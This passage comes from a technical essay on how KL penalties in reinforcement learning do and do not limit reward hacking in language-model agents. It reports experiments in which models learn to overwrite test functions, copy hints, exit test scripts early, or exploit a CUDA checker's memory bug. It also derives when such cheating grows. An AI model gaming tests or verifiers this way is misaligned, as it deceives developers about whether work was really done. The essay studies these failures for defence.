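Cohen and colleagues tested how an agent uses a fixed total divergence. They ran the experiment to accompany a theorem about reference policies trained by imitation, but its result is also directly relevant to the arithmetic above.

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. A small classifier rated the sentiment of each line from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, so the agent started out talking the way a teacher might in Mixtral's training text.

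The team first tried the usual penalty per token and could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. With a penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent made no initial progress. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy. At each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, then wrote the token, and the program deducted that token's log-ratio from the budget. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

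With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. Most of the divergence from these changes came in the first few replies. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence.

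With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies. It still used almost all of the budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success. Ten nats are enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

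The team trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens, with the same budgets as before. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A longer conversation gives the agent more time after the switch to silence, when staying silent adds almost no divergence. The agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens was silent more often than the agent with 10 nats over 256, even though both budgets allow the same divergence per token.

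The team also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had stayed closer to the reference policy.

| Question | Mixtral vs. 10 nats | Mixtral vs. 20 nats | 10 nats vs. 20 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which teacher is better? | 85% to 15% | 89% to 11% | 82% to 18% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 71% to 29% | 96% to 4% | 86% to 14% |

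In this small experiment, the team trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The agents had no tools, and the conversations were far shorter than most agents' runs. The team trained only a single layer that adjusted Mixtral's predictions, so a policy with more freedom might have found other strategies. The reward was also crude, and a better one might not have rewarded silence at all. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not verify their theorem, and describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment does show that an agent can use a modest total divergence to switch into a lasting pattern that the reference would rarely have begun.

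### Total divergence as a target

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token. The chain rule and the event bound support this advice, since the chance of an exploit in a run depends on the run's total. The silent teacher's budget of 20 nats was about 0.08 nats per token. The same budget spread over a run of 20,000 tokens would be only 0.001 nats per token, but it could still make the same rare events certain.

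Keeping the total small enough is much harder than measuring it. Suppose a developer wants a guarantee that an exploit the reference uses once in 10,000 runs will stay below 1%. The two-outcome inequality then requires a total divergence of at most about 0.04 nats per run. The successful runs that Zhu and colleagues measured had log-ratios thousands of times as large. A limit tight enough to provide this guarantee by arithmetic alone would also rule out most of what those agents had learned.

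## How the penalty treats honest and cheating solutions that both pass

The bounds above limit how common an exploit can become at a given divergence, but they don't determine how training divides probability between an exploit and an honest solution when the verifier accepts both. The exact solution to the training objective gives this division, provided that training reaches the optimum.

### The best policy under the penalty

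Earlier sections used the formula for the best policy without proving it. The proof is short. Write π for the trained policy, ref for the reference and r for the reward of a run. Training maximises

Σ π(run) × r(run) − β × Σ π(run) × ln [π(run) / ref(run)]

where both sums cover all possible runs. Now define a policy

π*(run) = ref(run) × exp(r(run)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

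r(run) = β × ln [π*(run) / ref(run)] + β ln Z

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference's probabilities cancel and leave

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the penalty in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of a Bayesian update, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. Here the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. The larger β is, the weaker the evidence. Korbak and colleagues favour the penalty because training on reward alone would push a model toward only its highest-scoring outputs, while the posterior keeps the reference's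 variety. That variety includes any cheating solutions the reference can produce.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same result for whole agent runs. It is exact when the same commands always return the same output, as is the minimum of ln(1/p) nats in the previous section.

### How much divergence a pass pays for

If the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the odds of passing under the best policy are exp(1/β) times those under the reference policy. A reward gain of 1 offsets the penalty for 1/β nats of divergence, if the program sums the divergence over the run.

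| β | Nats that a pass pays for | Factor on the odds of passing | An exploit reaches 50% if the reference uses it about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 28 | 1 time in 29 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 time in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 485 million | 1 time in 485 million |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 time in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The last column holds only if nothing else passes. The rule also holds only if the reward cannot exceed 1, since a larger reward can offset the penalty for proportionally more divergence.

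The rule makes it hard to choose a β that allows useful learning and still rules out exploits. The trained terminal agents that Zhu and colleagues studied had log-ratios of about 228 nats over a successful run. For the reward from a pass to exceed the penalty for that much divergence, β would have to be below about 0.0044. At that β, the reward from a pass obtained by an equally improbable exploit would also exceed the penalty.

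### Two solutions with the same grade

As the previous section noted, runs with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities under the best policy as under the reference, even when one passing run is honest and the other cheats. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proves the general result that, on any one task, the exploit share (the share of accepted attempts that use an exploit) is the same under both policies, whatever the value of β.

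Consider a hard task that the reference solves honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats on in 1%. It fails the remaining 98.9%.

| β | Honest passes | Cheating passes | Fails | Exploit share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference, no training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 21.6% | 76.2% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.0001% | 91% |

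Raising β from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts the hacking rate from 91% to 22%, but it also cuts the rate of honest solutions in the same proportion, from 9% to 2%. The stronger penalty makes the model pass less often without raising the share of passes that are honest.

The penalty even disfavors a policy that solves the task honestly every time. That policy has a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, while one that always passes and keeps the ten-to-one mixture of cheating and honest solutions has a divergence of 4.5 nats. Both earn the full reward, so the mixture scores higher on the penalized objective.

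As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches what *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model, which is the reference with all failing outputs removed. This is the minimum-divergence construction from the previous section. If β is exactly zero, all policies that always pass have the same objective value, including one that always cheats and one that never does. The exploit share then depends entirely on how training proceeds.

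The exploit share across a set of tasks can rise even though the share on each task stays fixed. Suppose the set also includes an easy task that the reference solves honestly 60% of the time and cheats on 0.6% of the time. Before training, nearly all accepted attempts come from the easy task, and about 3% of all accepted attempts are exploits. After training at β = 0.05, the model passes both tasks almost every time, so half of the accepted attempts come from the hard task and the combined exploit share is 46%. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would raise the combined share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they compute the share for each prompt before averaging.

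The trained policy inherits the reference policy's odds between the two solutions exactly only if both earn equal rewards. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and an honest attempt earns 0.8 while the exploit earns 1. The odds then shift toward the exploit by a factor of exp(0.2/β), which is about 2 at β = 0.3 and 55 at β = 0.05. If honest solutions earn 1 and a monitor catches some exploits, lowering their average reward to 0.8, the odds shift away from exploits by the same factors, so a weaker KL penalty makes the monitor more effective.

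### Why real training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach it. A verifier that accepts exploits makes the target bad. Real training also misses the target, and can produce more or less cheating than the formula predicts.

One reason is that training stops before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues) notes that the Bayesian result describes only the limit that training approaches. It adds that models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one successful approach and stop trying others that are just as good, which the optimal policy would not do.

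Sampling also favours whichever solution is already more common. In the hard task above, a group of eight attempts is about ten times as likely to include a cheating pass as an honest one, so training starts reinforcing the exploit long before it has seen many honest solutions. Li and colleagues give the rate for a simple policy with one adjustable number per response and no KL penalty. The log-odds between two accepted responses change in proportion to

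(probability of the first − probability of the second) × (1 − pass rate)

so the more common response pulls further ahead. If we apply this rule to the hard task until 99% of attempts pass, the odds of cheating against honest solving rise from 10 to 1 to about 850 to 1. On a task where honest solutions start out more common, the same process drives cheating down.

The formula also assumes that the policy can change its behaviour on one task without affecting the others. But a neural network uses the same weights for all tasks, so rewarding a trick on one task makes it more likely on others, and it becomes less likely on them if the verifier rejects it.

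### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues built an experiment small enough to compute every probability exactly. The prompts were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a transformer with 101,706 parameters. The team first trained it on examples, 3% of which demonstrated wrong answers that the verifier would later accept. After this training, the policy answered correctly 44% of the time and had an exploit share of 12.8%.

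For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The team varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, so every version of the verifier had the same number of errors. The table shows how far reinforcement learning without a KL penalty moved the exploit share from its starting value, averaged over ten repetitions. Adam and plain gradient descent are two standard ways of updating the weights.

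| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | One wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| GRPO, eight samples per prompt | −10 points | +66 points |
| Plain gradient descent | −8 points | +87 points |

Training nearly eliminated a wrong answer that was accepted on only one prompt, because training on the other 63 prompts kept penalising it through the shared weights. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every prompt, nothing penalised it, and with plain gradient descent the model ended up giving it everywhere and its accuracy fell to zero. The +3 in the first row is an average over results that varied widely, with final exploit shares between 2% and 56%.

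To test whether shared weights were responsible, the team gave each prompt its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of prompts that accepted a wrong answer made almost no difference. Even with the wrong answer that all 64 prompts accepted, the exploit share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 96%.

Li and colleagues also derived a rough condition for whether sharing weights makes a wrong answer more or less likely. The answer becomes more likely if the fraction of its probability that falls on prompts where it passes is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. This fraction gives more weight to prompts whose updates strongly affect each other. As training raises the pass rate, the condition becomes harder to meet, so a wrong answer can spread at first and then decline. The condition predicted the right direction 93% of the time for averages over prompts, but only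 70% of the time for single prompts.

The team then added a KL penalty. When each wrong answer passed on only one prompt, raising β to 0.3 brought the exploit share back to its starting value, as the formula predicts. Training without the penalty had helpfully suppressed these wrong answers, and with the penalty accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. Their return explains only part of the drop. With an exploit share of 12.8%, a policy that always passed would still be about 87% accurate, so the remaining loss comes from answers that failed outright. In this experiment the penalty held the model to the reference's mixture of right and wrong answers, which was worse than the mixture training would have reached without it.

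The setting is far from a coding agent's. Answers were two tokens long, the model had no tools, and the experimenters planted the wrong answers instead of letting the model find them. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates under Adam, training amplified even the wrong answers that were accepted on only one prompt. But widely accepted wrong answers did better than narrowly accepted ones at every learning rate where training was stable.

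### Does reinforcement learning inherit cheating or amplify it?

Researchers disagree about whether a trained model merely inherits its cheating from the base model or whether reinforcement learning makes it worse. Li and colleagues cite studies of random verifier errors as evidence for inheritance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that random errors in up to 20% of verdicts left performance within one point of training with a clean verifier. A theory by Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong answers disappear as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. But random errors are an easy case because no behaviour reliably triggers them, so the model can't learn to exploit them.

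Errors in a real test suite persist, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of the problems. Zhang rewarded one version of each model for passing the original tests and another for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem.

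Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from each base model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed a larger set. These counts predicted well which problems would later have wrong programs rewarded in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model. The share of that model's rewarded programs that were wrong hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs twice as long, with two of the models, also showed no growth in this share, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise. On 9 of 11 problems where wrong programs kept passing, the characteristic wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among those produced in training.

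Zhang trained without a KL penalty (β = 0), so the penalty cannot explain why the share stayed flat. Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs from the main model that were counted as wrongly accepted and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set. The wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, unlike the exploits that worry developers of agents, and a search found no sign of deliberate hacking.

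Results differ when a model can trigger the verifier's errors at will. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a verifier that lacked this flaw. When the word was "python", the models wrote code and invented its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

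In further tests with three-token phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. The verifier's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Results were worse when it accepted only answers on one side of the correct one, even though this halved the range of accepted errors.

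*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that tested the answer, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the others got better at the puzzle. After supervised training on data in which 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, one of the previously honest models went from a cheating rate near zero to 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after the same supervised training.

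*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports an even clearer case. A model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with only those two digits correct, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained a small model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

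Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Khalifa and colleagues report the hacking rate over all attempts. That rate can rise from 1% to 91% under pure inheritance, as in the hard task above, so a high final rate does not prove amplification. A fall in honest performance is better evidence of it. With a pass/fail reward, the best policy solves a task honestly at least as often as the reference does, because Z is at most exp(1/β) and so no passing run loses probability. Inheritance therefore cannot explain the "python" collapse, or why two of Khalifa and colleagues' models got worse at solving the puzzle as they learned to cheat. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, a model that matched its examples and then inherited their mixture would have ended up about 50% correct.

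Both accounts are therefore right about some settings, and Li and colleagues suggest that the difference is how widely an exploit works. The errors that Zhang's test suites accepted were specific to single problems, while rewriting a test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues have not tested this idea on full-sized language models, and Egashira and colleagues' results complicate it. Their verifier accepted the chosen phrase on every prompt, yet phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer. How often the model already uses an exploit evidently matters too.

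If the suggestion is right, coding agents are closer to the case where cheating grows, because ending a test script early or overwriting the tests can work on any task with a careless verifier. A KL penalty strong enough to bring the policy near the formula's optimum would then limit this growth, but only by returning the share of passing solutions that cheat to its level under the reference policy. That share may already be high on tasks that the reference policy can rarely solve honestly.

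### Telling the two apart

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the exploit share to grow. They assume that training follows the exact gradient of the reward and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the log-probability of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers fastest, and let q be the exploit share. The share grows when

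(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so exploits that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is negative if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour correct answers over exploits, and it can then outweigh the second term.

A developer cannot check this condition from the training record, because doing so requires knowing which accepted answers are correct. Swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are exploits would not change the verifier's verdicts, or any reward, gradient or divergence computed from them. An adjustment that reduces exploits in the original case would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped one. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the policy and the verifier, including regularization,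 can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers.

Independently checking some of the accepted answers shows which of those are exploits. In the digit task, the team checked a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the exploits it found. The model then answered 95.2% of test prompts correctly.

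## Rare exploits with very large rewards

The exploits discussed so far earn at most 1, the reward for a pass. An agent has to use such an exploit often before its average reward changes much, and the event bound limits how often it can use it at a given divergence. But some tasks have no maximum reward. If an exploit earns a million times as much as honest work, an agent that uses it in one run out of a thousand gets nearly all its reward from cheating, and its KL divergence hardly changes.

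### The cost of cheating occasionally

Suppose the reference uses an exploit with probability p, and the trained policy uses it in a fraction α of its runs and otherwise behaves like the reference. If α is larger than p, the two-outcome formula behind the event bound gives a divergence a little under α ln(α/p). Because the logarithm is multiplied by α, using the exploit only occasionally adds little divergence.

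If the reference policy uses an exploit once in a billion runs, using it every time requires a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference. Using it once in a thousand runs requires at most 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014 nats. If honest runs earn about 1 and the exploit earns 1,000,000, this small change raises the average reward from about 1 to about 1,001. A developer who reads 100 of the agent's runs has a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

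A KL budget does not solve the problem. The 0.04-nat budget in the earlier example was tight enough to keep an exploit below 1% of runs, but it would allow this policy, whose KL divergence is only a third of that limit.

### Heavy and light tails

Whether a policy can gain a very large reward with only a small KL divergence depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. In a light-tailed distribution, such as human height, the chance of exceeding a level falls at least exponentially as the level rises. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, the chance eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if two people have a billion dollars between them, one probably has almost all of it.

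The table shows the divergence, α ln(α/p), for a policy that exceeds a reward level t in a fraction α = 1/t of its runs, which raises its average reward by about 1. The reference policy exceeds t with probability p, which is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case. The other two columns use an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

| Level t | Heavy tail | Exponential (light) | Normal (light) |
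| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.46 nats | 0.77 nats | 5.1 nats |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 500,000 |

When rewards under the reference policy have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence by seeking rarer and larger rewards. This is not possible with a light tail, where a given gain requires some minimum divergence.

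### What the theorems establish

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit.

The proof follows the same steps as the table. Choose a level t, and scale up all the reference's runs with rewards above t by a common factor until their total probability is c/t. Scale down the rest to compensate. The average reward rises by about c or more, and the divergence is at most about

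(c/t) × ln(1/reference's chance of exceeding t)

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The proof, like the exact results in earlier sections, assumes that the same commands always return the same results.

Two further theorems concern true value, meaning what the developer wants. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true value plus an error, and show that a light-tailed quantity can rise only slightly when the divergence is small. So if true value is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

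Under the other theorem, weakening the penalty keeps increasing true value if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. The closed-form optimum suggests why. It multiplies each run's probability by exp(reward/β), which is exp(value/β) × exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the value, the second factor doesn't affect how the policy's true value is distributed.

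Exploits violate the independence assumption, since the reward's error is largest on runs where the agent skipped the work. Without independence, a light tail is not enough to make an agent's reward safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example where all the tails are light but the guarantee fails. True value follows a normal distribution, and the reward is wrong only for outputs whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for ever higher reward then picks mediocre outputs with large errors, so true value falls back to average.

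The first theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed β, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. A heavy-tailed reward makes the constant Z in the closed-form optimum infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no optimal policy. The low-divergence policies matter more when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to reach a target. A policy at the cap can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and Kwa and colleagues argue that its quality in other runs is more likely to fall than the frequency of its exploits.

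They produced this failure deliberately in a small language model, Pythia 1B. They used a reward model as a stand-in for true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adapted β during training to target a divergence of 0.5. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many "the"s. Later it filled its replies with the word, and the reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

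The problem can also arise without KL regularization. Kwa and colleagues also simulated drawing up to 65,536 samples and keeping the one with the highest reward. When the errors in the reward were normally distributed, true value always rose with the number of samples. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions they tried, true value rose at first, then began to fall after hundreds or thousands of samples.

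### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama 2 chat model. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

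Random sampling rarely finds the highest-scoring strings, so the team also searched for them with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. Using this string in 1% of replies, at the 13.35 nats of divergence mentioned in the first section, raises the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy with the same divergence could instead make every reply as good as the reference policy's best one in 600,000.

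Kwa and colleagues concluded that these reward models were probably light-tailed. They warned that their search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and that future rewards might differ. They also concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked. Earlier experiments had found that true quality declines under heavy optimization even with a penalty. If the tails are light, this decline probably occurs because error and value are dependent.

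Later work has not settled how common heavy tails are. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory and includes training experiments, but these either added heavy tails to the rewards artificially or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail for each prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the "tail" describes how often replies come close to the maximum and cannot reveal unlimited rewards.

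### Which agent rewards have a limit?

The reward for passing tests has a maximum of 1, whether it is pass/fail or the fraction of tests passed, so an exploit used in one run out of a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. Profit has no maximum, and neither do many game scores or measures of how much faster a program runs.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with this last kind of reward. The agent writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and revises them over several turns after seeing test results. A correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speed-up, which is the running time of a standard implementation divided by the kernel's own. The team set β to 0. In their trials, penalties with β at 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making training more stable.

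Most of the exploits that Baronio and colleagues describe were ordinary cheating. Some models copied the standard implementation, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on it. Such a program is correct and runs at the standard speed, so it earns about 1.3. That is more than a model would otherwise earn if it can't write a working kernel, but it is not a rare, very large reward. In response, the team added rules that gave these programs zero reward and started from a stronger model.

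Baronio and colleagues also found a bug that could have allowed much larger rewards. The checker ran the standard implementation first, and the tested kernel could then reuse the memory that held the standard implementation's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would still pass, and it would run faster because it did less work. If the standard implementation took 10 milliseconds and a nearly empty kernel took 0.01, the reward would be about 1,000. They fixed the bug by running the tested kernel first.

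GRPO limits the effect of such a reward in a way that the theorems don't cover. The version in *Kevin* divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group, so in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9, whether the attempt earned a reward of 1,000 or a million. The exploit still gets the largest possible advantage, and the differences between the honest attempts' advantages shrink to almost nothing.

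Capping each run's reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no run can then earn enough to make up for being rare. According to Kwa and colleagues, capping only the average reward would not work, because a policy could still reach the cap with a few enormous rewards and otherwise copy the reference. A cap can also distort the task. For example, capped rewards give a trading agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't prevent exploits that earn the same reward as an honest pass, such as overwriting the tests.

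### Chi-squared divergence

Another remedy is to replace KL divergence with a measure that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, such as chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. For a rare exploit, the chi-squared divergence is about α²/p. In the example at the start of this section, it is about 1,000, while the KL divergence is about 0.014 nats.

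This limits what rare jackpots can add. The rise in average reward can never exceed

standard deviation of the reward under the reference × √(chi-squared divergence)

In the example, the standard deviation is about 32, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can gain at most about 32, not 1,000. This limit fails if the reward distribution's tail is so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite. Zhang and colleagues prove related limits for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that excludes these cases. They use Rényi divergence, one version of which is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In their experiments, regularizing with Rényi divergence kept the reward closer to a more reliable measure of quality than regularizing with KL did.

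*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the best policies under a KL penalty with and without an added chi-squared term. With a maximum reward of R, KL alone lets a response become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. In the earlier example, where the reference uses an exploit once in a million attempts, KL alone at β = 0.1 allows a rate of 2%. Solving the paper's formula for the same case with the chi-squared term gives about nine in a million.

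But the chi-squared term holds back rare honest solutions just as much. Under their formula, as under KL, a response's probability ratio to the reference depends only on its reward, so exploits make up the same share of a task's passes as they did under the reference. On the hard task from the previous section, the same β raises honest passes from 0.1% to 0.9% and cheating passes from 1% to 8.7%, so cheating still accounts for 91% of passes.

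Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of human comparisons. They compared it with DPO, which learns directly from such comparisons and has KL regularization built in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, after one pass through the data, the chi-squared method beat the baseline 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the figures were 48% and 38%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.005, the chi-squared method still won about half the time, while DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. The chi-squared method was evidently much less sensitive to a weak penalty than DPO, at least for single replies.

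### Regularizing the states an agent visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to the states that an agent visits, rather than to its choice of action in each state. One of the paper's simulated agents gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, each action looks almost the same as the reference policy's. Over a long run, though, the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range, and comparing the states reveals this.

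Their theorem assumes that the reward and true value have a correlation r across the states and actions the reference visits. If we measure each improvement in standard deviations under the reference, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [reward improvement − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, any reward improvement above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. A KL divergence over states would not give this guarantee, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to it.

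Computing how often a policy visits each state is impractical, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states from the reference policy's. For each state and action, this network estimates the log of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. The researchers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows exponentially with this estimate, and they alternate between training the second network and training the policy.

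The table gives the median true reward over five repetitions (higher is better), using the best penalty strength for each method. "Visits" means the combinations of state and action that the policy reaches. In the tomato-watering game, a robot can earn reward by standing in a spot where all the plants look watered even if they aren't.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
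| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Nearly all the gain for insulin came from comparing visits rather than actions, while most of the gain in the tomato game came from using chi-squared divergence rather than KL. The team also trained a chatbot, where each episode is one reply, so comparing visits is the same as comparing actions. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL results varied. All of these scores are somewhat too favorable, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

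None of these teams tested chi-squared regularization on a language-model agent that uses tools. Laidlaw and colleagues say that penalizing visits and penalizing actions will soon differ for such agents, but the only language model they tested was the chatbot. Long transcripts would be a serious obstacle, because KL divergence adds up over tokens while 1 plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies. If a steady drift adds up to 20 nats over a long run, as in the earlier example, the chi-squared divergence is around 10<sup>17</sup>, even if the drift consists only of harmless changes in wording.

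A developer might avoid this by defining the state as the contents of the agent's sandbox, such as which files have changed, and leaving out the transcript. Overwriting a test file would then incur a large penalty however the agent worded its commands, if the reference policy rarely overwrites tests.

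## What the reference model has learned about cheating

The calculations so far used an assumed probability that the reference model cheats, such as 1 in 10,000. The real probability depends on the model's training text and on the context in which it acts.

### Where the probability comes from

A pretrained model learns to predict human text, so it gives some probability to anything people might write in a given situation. People write a lot about getting past tests. Python's documentation explains `sys.exit`, manuals for testing software explain how to change the way it reports results, and programmers complain online about colleagues who deleted a failing test. Newer text also includes research papers and news stories about AI models that cheat. A model trained on this text can usually write an exploit when asked, and has a small chance of writing one unasked.

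That small chance can be enough for reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, earned reward for solving programming problems but could also earn it by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The prompt didn't mention this exploit, and the model hadn't been trained on it beforehand. The model still learned it in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and went on to use it 79% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, so the original model, or one that training had changed only slightly, must sometimes have overwritten the function on its own.

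### Knowledge and inclination

A model knows an exploit if it can carry it out when asked, and is inclined to use it if it does so unasked. The KL penalty depends on the reference model's inclination, because the penalty uses that model's probabilities in the context of the training task, which normally doesn't ask for cheating.

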